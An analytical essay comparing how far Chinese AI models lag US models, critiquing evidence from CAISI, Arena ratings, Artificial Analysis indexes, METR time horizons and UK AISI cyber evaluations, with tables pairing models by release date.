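Outsiders cannot check PortBench, because CAISI keeps its tasks private, as a held-out test requires. CAISI does explain that the score is the share of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes. Anyone can repeat the tests on the public benchmarks in the suite.

Brand and Lambert also criticise the simple agent program. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and Brand and Lambert think a fair comparison should use each model's preferred tools and prompts. They contrast the low scores on rewriting programs with a real case in which developers moved Bun, a large software project, to another programming language, changing a million lines of code. Better tools would presumably raise American scores too, so the effect on the lag is unclear. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones in real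 use, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

CAISI has made some allowances for the Chinese models. It ran them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and in July it used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics problems because scores were 5–10% lower without it. But in the July capability tests it also switched off the US models' external safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right way to measure what the models can do, but it means that some of the American lead, especially in hacking, is in abilities that ordinary customers cannot use.

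The cost comparison in the V4 report is much narrower than the comparison of capabilities. CAISI compared V4's costs only with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it found that was neither much weaker on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The calculation covers only tasks that both models solved and leaves out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, so it gives little information about the cost of the hard tasks on which V4 was weakest. Price doesn't affect the capability scores because CAISI limits tokens rather than spending, whereas a customer with a fixed budget might let a cheap model work for longer.

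The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts exports to Chinese companies, including Z.ai. When CAISI's first report on DeepSeek came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

Some evidence also points to political control over when results appear. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months while the department's leaders hesitated. Committing to a suite of tests in advance would not prevent this, because officials can still decide which findings the public sees and when. The author wants restrictions on Chinese models and complains mainly that the testing was too slow,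 so he has no obvious motive to cast doubt on the results.

Not all of the published findings favour the United States. In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance, but seven months later it found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on most benchmarks. British testers have no stake in Lutnick's claim, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports, as CAISI did, that GLM-5.2 is comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, at least on shorter tasks.

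It is also unclear which answer a partisan agency would prefer. A long lag suggests that American policy is working, while a short one supports the case for restrictions. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind, particularly in cybersecurity. It cited NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, but that finding doesn't measure the lag behind the US frontier. For a comparison with the frontier, the committee relied on an American developer, which had found GLM-5.3 comparable at building attacks to Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced five months earlier.

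## Public leaderboards, percentage gaps and developers' own claims

Two weeks before CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) concluded that the gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Stanford HAI put the US lead at 2.7%. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in Fortune that China had nearly closed the gap, and in October analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap using a different test.

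These small percentages are compatible with a lag of several months, because they are shares of a score and depend on how the scale is built and how hard the test is.

### Votes on Arena

Stanford HAI took its figure from Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, a preview of ByteDance's Seed 2.0, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating.

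That percentage means very little, because the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any prediction about which model voters prefer. Only the difference d between two ratings matters, and the Elo formula turns it into the stronger model's expected share of the votes:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 39, voters should prefer Claude Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, Vicuna-13B, by 174 points, so voters should have preferred GPT-4 about 73% of the time.

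Rating gaps can also be converted into time. The top US rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, 39 points is about five months of progress, so the gap has not closed. The conversion is rough, but it also gives a plausible result for February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind OpenAI's o1. That converts to less than a month, and R1's lag on Epoch AI's index was about a month.

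Votes are good evidence of which answers people like on the questions they ask. They are weaker evidence of ability, because many questions are easy enough for both models, and people then choose by tone or at random. Stanford HAI used ratings that Arena had adjusted for style, which removes only part of this problem. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, DeepSeek was 38th on Arena's text leaderboard on 7 July and OpenAI was only tenth, which few people would take as OpenAI's true rank in ability.

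Developers can also tailor their models to the voters. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argued that companies could test or swap model variants on Arena outside the public record. The researchers also found that extra training data in Arena's style raised scores on tests derived from Arena. In the best-known accusation of this kind, critics said that Meta, an American company, had tuned special variants of Llama 4 for leaderboards. Meta disputed the criticism.

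### Why percentages shrink near the top of a test

Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap between Chinese and US models using LiveBench, a public leaderboard that scores models on questions with checkable answers. Mint reports that the gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in the October analysis. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6% (2026)*, from ChinaTechNews, reports 6% for June. A single release can change the gap considerably. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and the October figure is based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model.

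A percentage gap can shrink like this even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. In the invented example below, the leader's odds of answering a question correctly triple every six months, and the follower always matches the leader's score six months later.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Gap as a share of the leader's score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
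| 6 | 75% | 50% | 25 | 33% | 6 months |
| 12 | 90% | 75% | 15 | 17% | 6 months |
| 18 | 96.4% | 90% | 6.4 | 7% | 6 months |
| 24 | 98.8% | 96.4% | 2.4 | 2% | 6 months |

No model can score more than 100%, so the leader's score rises more slowly as it nears that limit, and the follower's score gets closer to it. A journalist who based a headline on the fifth column would report that the follower had almost caught up.

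The ceiling probably doesn't explain the whole fall in the gap on LiveBench, though. In October, DeepSeek's model had odds of 4.3 to 1 of answering correctly and Anthropic's had odds of 5.0 to 1, a ratio of 1.17. With the same ratio in May, the gap would have been 9% only if the leading model had scored about 42%, half the October score. A gap of 15% would have been impossible at any score. Chinese models therefore seem to have really gained ground on LiveBench during 2026, assuming its questions stayed about equally hard.

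It is less clear how much they gained in general. On LiveBench, V4.1 Flash scored 3% below the leader but gave 14% more wrong answers. In late October it scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, a gap of 45% by Bloomberg Intelligence's method.

### The Artificial Analysis index in the autumn of 2026

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of nine tests. The company changes the tests, weights or grading every few months, and lists nine versions for 2026. The change to version 4.0 in January cut the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*.

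Scores from different versions therefore can't be compared. Alibaba's small model Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 in August (Willison, 2026) and 20 in late November. Anthropic's leading model scored 65 in both June and November, but the June score was for Claude Fable 5 on version 4.0 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*), and the November score was for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 5.0.1. The equal scores therefore don't show that Anthropic made no progress in those five months. Raschka (2026) copies the scores into a public gallery of models and keeps each version's results on separate cards for this reason.

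The gap between two models is meaningful only if both scores come from the same version. Moonshot's best model led or shared the lead among open-weight models on each of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Version | Leader | Moonshot's best model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| Late July | 4.1 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | Kimi K3, 57 | 4 |
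| October, before the revision | 4.3 | not given | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| 28 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| Late November | 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

The April and July figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) and *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

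The gap grew by 15 points in about a month, and nine of those points came from the change of method. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the gap between the same models went from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5.0.

The other six points came mostly from new US models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, and Claude Fable 5.2 had passed it by mid-November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable 5.2 scored seven points more than Claude Opus 5.5 had in October, while Kimi K3.1 Pro gained one point. Version 5.0.1 also regraded a physics test that carries 10% of the weight, so the six points are approximate. Z.ai had reportedly delayed its releases, which left K3.1 Pro as the Chinese leader.

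Only those six points are evidence that Chinese models fell further behind in the autumn. The other nine show that the earlier three-point gap depended heavily on the choice of tests.

It is less clear why the new tests were so much harder for the Chinese models. IT之家 attributes this to private questions, which remove the gains developers had made by training for public tests. The share of the index based on private tasks or answers did rise, from 45% in Artificial Analysis's version 4.3 to 60% in version 5.0. But the two tests that IT之家 says have the widest gaps, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, are public. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. That test accounts for about three of the 12 points.

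Difficulty probably explains much of the larger gap. Leading models score further below the maximum on a harder test, so the same difference in ability produces a larger gap in points. Tom's Hardware instead names Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge and hallucination, as one of the additions that hurt Chinese models, but Omniscience has been in the index since January and its weight did not change in October.

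Even an 18-point lead needs careful interpretation. Claude Opus 5.5's score varies by 23 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, and the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. At the lowest setting it would score about 35, below the 46 that Kimi K3.1 Pro got in October. The grading could also favour American models slightly. In AA-Briefcase, an office-work test that counts for 15% of the overall score, the judges are versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to limit any bias towards a model's own family, but none is Chinese.

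Small gaps are even less reliable. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade some of its tests. Most scores changed by less than a point, but one version of Meta's Muse Spark gained 2.7 points, almost as much as the 3-point gap between Kimi K3 and the leader in July.

Lags based on the index tend to be short. yaroslavvb used it to put DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the first closed model with the same score, the smallest lag in that record. In July, agents and coding made up 58% of the index's weight. scaling01 therefore treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness, but objects that it does not account for each test's difficulty. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index along with version 5.0. This index is modelled partly on Epoch AI's and puts models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale. It is a better basis for measuring lags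 over time than the headline index.

### What the developers claim

When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. That gap is shorter than CAISI's estimate of eight months, but longer than the two months that DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggested.

Z.ai more boldly claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 just 19 days earlier, so the claim implied a lag of weeks, but CAISI's coding tests did not support it.

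Moonshot published the most results. Its table for Kimi K3 covers 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. GPT-5.6 Sol had then been out for a week and Fable 5 for just over five weeks. On these numbers K3 was behind Fable 5 and level with Sol, since two equally good models would often split 35 tests 19 to 16.

Counting wins gives every benchmark equal weight and ignores the size of each win. Of the 35 benchmarks, 12 test vision, 12 test agents, 8 test coding, and only 3 test reasoning and knowledge. scaling01 accepts the table as evidence that K3 was comparable to the US frontier models at coding, but not that it was better overall than Opus 4.8 or Sol.

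Self-reported scores are often accurate, like the DeepSeek result that CAISI reproduced, although Stanford HAI notes that independent testers have sometimes found lower scores than developers reported. A bigger weakness is that developers decide what to leave out. Moonshot's table omits tests of hacking, biology, chemistry and very long documents, as well as the number of tokens K3 needs to reach an answer. It also has no serious mathematics benchmark. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, preliminary results put it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

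## How the lag differs by kind of task

Kimi K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, but in July 2026 voters preferred the web pages it made to those of every US model. The ECI put K3 4.4 months behind, a single figure that does not show such large differences between tasks.

The table below gives one or two tests for each kind of task. The lag is the time from the release of the first US model that scored at least as high as the Chinese model to the release of the Chinese model. For some tests, the table gives only a minimum lag, because the oldest US model in the comparison was already ahead.

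| Kind of task | Test and date | Leading US result | Leading Chinese result | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath, July 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, ahead of Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | more than 7 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, 79% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 46% | more than 2 |
| Coding (web pages) | WebDev Arena, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1,634 points | Kimi K3, 1,678 points | none |
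| Coding (command line) | Terminal-Bench 4.0, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 66.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.7% | about 1 |
| Agentic office work | GDPval-AA, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 1,866 points | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1,846 points | about 1 |
| Long software tasks | METR time horizon, November 2025 | GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes | Kimi K2 Thinking, 58 minutes | about 8 |
| Cyber | ExploitBench, July 2026 | Average of the best models, 76% | Kimi K3, 32% | at least 3 (4 to 7 for GLM-5.2 in UK tests) |
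| Understanding images | BenchCAD with tools, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 96.2% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 92.7% | more than 1.5 |
| Generating video | No shared test | – | Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 | unknown |
| Factual reliability | False claims in Moonshot's stress test, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 5.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 8.3% | more than 1.5 |

Moonshot itself reported the scores for Terminal-Bench, BenchCAD and factual reliability. The dates also affect the comparison, because the eight-month lag on long software tasks dates from almost a year before the one-month lag on office work.

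### Mathematics and abstract reasoning

Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes FrontierMath as a set of 350 original problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 exceptionally hard ones in Tier 4. Many of the 350 would take a specialist hours or days. A model gets a point only if its final answer is correct.

In late 2025, Epoch AI's math tests put Chinese open-weight models about seven months behind on Tiers 1 to 3, according to AIgazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*. The best Chinese models were also about seven months behind on the ECI that winter, so mathematics at this level was not a special weakness. Chinese models solved almost none of the Tier 4 problems, so their lag there could not yet be calculated. Each Tier 4 problem is worth two percentage points, so even one or two correct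 answers would do little to show how far behind a model is.

By the summer, mathematics did look like a weakness. GPT-5.2 Pro, which still beat Kimi K3 in Epoch AI's preliminary results, dates from 11 December 2025, so K3 was more than seven months behind in mathematics. That is at least two and a half months longer than its lag on the ECI. Chinese developers seem to have caught up in general during the first half of 2026, but not in hard mathematics. This conclusion rests on one model, though, and another Chinese developer's model might have done better.

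The lag does not show up in easier mathematics. In Z.ai's own results, reported in The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, GLM-5.2 scored 99.2% on the 2026 AIME, an American high-school competition. In the same table, it trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by about ten points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects.

The evidence on abstract reasoning is thinner. In CAISI's tests on ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored well below Claude Opus 4.6, which is more than two months older. A comment on *How far behind are open models?* points out that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored below Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is a lag of more than six months, slightly longer than K2.5's lag on the ECI.

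### Coding

Kimi K3 was the first open model to lead WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages that models have built. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives it 1,678 points against 1,634 for Claude Fable 5. By the Elo formula, voters should prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 56% of the time. scaling01 puts K3 level with Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well models write code that uses graphics chips efficiently. This skill matters more to the AI race than web design does, because faster code makes AI experiments cheaper.

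In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text). Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on realistic command-line tasks with limited resources. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 58.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%.

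These scores are less reassuring for Chinese developers than they look. K3 had scored only 13% on the same test, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so the score rose by more than 50 points in three months. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects, the same extra training raised the score only from 56% to 61%. K3 may have failed Terminal-Bench for some narrow reason, such as running out of time, or Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro on very similar tasks. In either case, the jump probably exaggerates how much the model improved at coding. When Artificial Analysis revised its index a few days later, a related test, Terminal-Bench-Science, had one of the widest gaps between US and Chinese models.

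An older comparison on WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that DeepSeek-R1 did not catch up on it with the closed reasoning models, the first of which was already four months old. The smallest lag Epoch AI has found for Chinese models on the ECI is four months, probably for R1, so R1 lagged further behind on WeirdML, though perhaps only slightly. DeepSeek's May 2025 update had still not caught up with o1 on WeirdML.

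### Long agentic work

In an agentic task, a model uses tools over many steps to do something such as change a codebase or prepare a financial report. GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs, compares models' work on professional tasks of this kind and turns the results into Elo-style ratings. K3.1 Pro scored 1,846 points, 312 more than K3, and only Claude Opus 5.5 and Meta's new Muse Wonder scored higher. The 20-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 means a judge should prefer the American model's work about 53% of the time.

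According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0 both counted towards version 4.3.2 of the company's main index. K3.1 Pro's gains on these two tests therefore help explain why it came within three points of the leader on that index, just before a revision widened the gap to twelve.

METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measures something closer to endurance. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's results for Chinese models in 2025 suggest that the lag on such work grew:

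- METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) put open-weight models level with the best models of six months earlier.
- METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed R1, from January, roughly at the frontier of September 2024, a lag of four months. On a separate test of AI research tasks, R1 was only comparable to GPT-4o, which was eight months old.
- DeepSeek's models from the middle of 2025 matched the frontier of late 2024, according to a summary of METR's work by PulseAugur's *METR*.
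- Kimi K2 Thinking, from November, had a horizon of 58 minutes, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February, according to the comment on *How far behind are open models?*. That is a lag of about eight months.

Kimi K2 Thinking did much better on shorter work with tools. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* reports that it scored six percentage points higher than GPT-5 Codex on one tool-use test. On Humanity's Last Exam, it trailed GPT-5 by about four points without tools but led by three with them, though the second comparison uses Moonshot's own figures. GLM-5.2 almost tied with Claude Opus 4.8 on one tool-use test, MCP-Atlas, but fell well behind on another, Tool-Decathlon.

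The update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which runs to May 2026, lists no later Chinese model. METR warns that the list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Testing an open model requires a hosting company that runs it correctly and, because the tasks are private, keeps no data. METR's work therefore does not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro's near-tie on office tasks extends to projects that take a person days.

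One way to make up for a lag is to try more often. louismegatron, in *louismegatron's Shortform*, argues that Chinese models can match US ones on METR's older task set if users run them twice, and that this still costs less. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Two attempts raise a 40% chance of success to 64%. But someone has to recognise which attempt worked, and extra attempts don't help with a task that the model always fails. METR found that GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always succeeded on another third. If Chinese models behave similarly, extra attempts help them with only some of the tasks that a stronger model can do.

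### Cyber

The UK's AI Security Institute has studied the lag in hacking more closely than anyone has studied the lag in other fields. In July 2026, it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with some technical background to problems that require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months at every level of difficulty, and V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

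The longer tests use simulated networks. GLM-5.2's seven-month lag comes from the main test, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro did worse on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was behind the hacking frontier even when new. That result implies a lag of more than seven months, so UK AISI's published range of four to seven months does not include it. UK AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has only a few of them.

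UK AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag has shortened most clearly on the short tasks. On the network, GLM-5.2's lag is still within that range.

UK AISI also warned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. The joint test of Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July, suggests that K3 did not:

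| Test | Best US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| ExploitBench, tasks in which the model reached the most severe outcome | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 28.5 of 32 | 17 | 11 |

K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models completed it in six and seven. The network has no active defenders, so completing the attack does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

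The joint test doesn't measure the lag in months, but CAISI's earlier assessment of GLM-5.2 allows a rough minimum estimate. In that assessment, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, scored well above K3's 32% on ExploitBench, so K3 was at least about three months behind. GLM-5.2 scored three points lower there than in the joint test, too small a difference to change the order.

K3's overall hacking score is also less certain than other models' scores, because the institutes estimated it from ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.3, which an American developer found comparable to Mythos Preview at building attacks, may have narrowed the gap further in August.

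The Chinese models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, one run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The price of one Claude run would pay for about 70 with V4 Pro, so a model that succeeds only occasionally matters more than its average result suggests.

### Images, video and factual reliability

BenchCAD tests whether a model can write code that rebuilds an object in three dimensions from pictures showing it at several angles, as ITHome's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 正式发布* explains. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 92.7% with tools, a few points below Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without tools it scored 72.8%, almost exactly the same as Claude Opus 5.5.

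Surge AI's *DAYJOB* ranks models on Chartography, which tests the reading of specialised charts such as survival curves and contour maps. US models hold the first four places, led by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 71.6%. The fourth scored 53.6%, so any Chinese model in the ranking is at least 18 points behind the leader. Chartography is a narrow test of vision, and it also rewards coding.

The ECI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index do not measure video generation. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 came out within three weeks of each other in early 2026, according to *Chinese labs shipped seven major models in the past three weeks*, and both produce 4K video. Chinese developers may well lead in this skill, but only a comparison of videos made from the same instructions could confirm it, because resolution does not measure quality.

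The gap in factual reliability seems small, but the tests are weak. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* gives hallucination rates of 39.3% for Kimi K2.6 and 36.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026. A model can lower its rate by declining to answer, so a low rate does not prove that it knows more.

In Moonshot's stress test, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro, which is still about 1.5 times GPT-6 Astra's 5.5%. Moonshot chose questions that models tend to get wrong, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use.

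### Why the lags differ

The lag depends more on a task's difficulty and length than on its subject. Chinese models match US ones on competition mathematics but trail on the harder FrontierMath. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short hacking tasks and by seven on the simulated network. UK AISI could not tell whether models stalled on the network because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. If the second explanation is right, part of the lag in hacking reflects weaker agentic ability.

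How easily a computer can check answers doesn't explain where Chinese models are behind. Their lag is among the longest on FrontierMath, which a computer can grade, yet they led in July in web design, which depends on human taste. Easy checking is a common explanation for fast progress because developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and works best when a computer can do the grading.

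The supply of training tasks fits the evidence better. Competition problems and coding exercises are plentiful, but research-level mathematics problems have to be written by experts, and US companies have far more money to pay them. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of task at once, and Interconnects describes companies buying data for the benchmarks on which they trail. If this explanation is right, a Chinese lag should be long on a new test and shrink once developers obtain similar tasks. That fits the jump on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and, less clearly, R1's longer lag on WeirdML. It also means some of the catching up is narrower than the scores suggest.

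Distillation could explain K3's weakness in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Claude. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so those answers would include little of it, and K3 could match US models at ordinary coding while falling far behind on ExploitBench. This is plausible for K3, but it doesn't explain the lag in mathematics, since US models don't refuse mathematical questions.

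Moonshot's results for K3.1 Pro are also evidence against it, if they are accurate. The company trained one version of the model with cybersecurity material and one without. On its internal hacking test, the version with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the version without it solved 81.0%, compared with 33.3% for K3, according to kv.by. Most of the improvement over K3 therefore did not depend on the cybersecurity material, which suggests that hacking skill comes largely with general skill at coding and long tasks. Filters on hacking answers would then give only limited protection. The evidence is slight, though, because the percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, on which the two versions would differ by only two tasks.

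The two versions also show that priorities can create a lag. Moonshot chose the version without hacking data for its open-weight release because it does not want open models to add to offensive capabilities. Tests of the downloadable model will therefore understate what Moonshot can build. Priorities may have the opposite effect in video, since ByteDance and Kuaishou run large short-video platforms, which give them plenty of footage and an obvious use for the results.

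## Chinese model releases from 2023 to 2026 and the US models they matched

Pairing each Chinese model with a US model that did equally well on some test gives a lag that is easier to picture than an index score. It also shows which Chinese companies caught up.

The ECI rows in the table below use scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Two later rows use newer indexes. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a closed US model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The last column gives the lag that the developers' own results or claims suggested on release day.

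| Chinese model | US model at the same level | Test | Lag in months | Lag by the developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.0, October 2023 | none confirmed | – | – | 7 (GPT-4) |
| Yi-34B, November 2023 | Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | Hugging Face leaderboard | 3.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | ECI | 13.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | ECI | 3.0 | 2 (Llama 3.1-405B) |
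| Yi-Lightning, October 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Votes on Arena | 5 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | ECI | 1.1 | 1 (o1) |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | o1, December 2024 | ECI | 6.8 | 3 (GPT-4.1) |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | o3, April 2025 | ECI | 3.3 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | o3, April 2025 | ECI | 6.7 | 3 (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | CAISI's tests | 8 | 2 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
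| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | CAISI's tests | 6 | under 1 (just below Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | ECI | 4.4 | under 1 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Best closed models of early 2026 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 | 2 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | A closed model from July 2026 | Progress Index | 3 | 1 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
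| Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Votes on web pages | 2.4 | 2 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| GLM-5.4, November 2026 | none yet | no published results | – | – |

### One Chinese model with two partners

A Chinese model's estimated lag can depend on which US model it is matched with, and the match can change with the test. Kimi K2 Thinking slightly outscored GPT-5 on one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, which suggests that Moonshot caught up in three months. On METR's software tasks, it only equalled Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests a lag of more than eight months. Both results come from independent testers, and both estimates are defensible.

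The same freedom to choose which pairs of models to compare can make the lag appear to shrink or grow. It falls from 14 months to one if the comparison starts with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 and ends with Claude Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro, but rises from one month to eight if it starts with o1 and R1 and ends with GPT-5 and V4 Pro.

Using the same tests for every year would not solve the problem. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a fixed set is unfair to some generations of models. They also claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but matching a US model after four months, as K3 did, may still have been a greater achievement than R1 matching one after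 a month.

### From Ernie Bot to the first match for GPT-4

Baidu, the owner of China's largest search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The presentation used recorded demonstrations, and the general public could not use the chatbot until the end of August. In October, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that the new Ernie 4.0 was in no way inferior to GPT-4. If he was right, China matched GPT-4 in seven months. On the ECI, the first Chinese model to match it was DeepSeek-V2, released almost 14 months after GPT-4.

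Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had started earlier. According to Interconnects, it released GLM-130B in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and its first chat model on the same day as GPT-4. But it did not set a Chinese record in the ECI table above until April 2026, with GLM-5.1.

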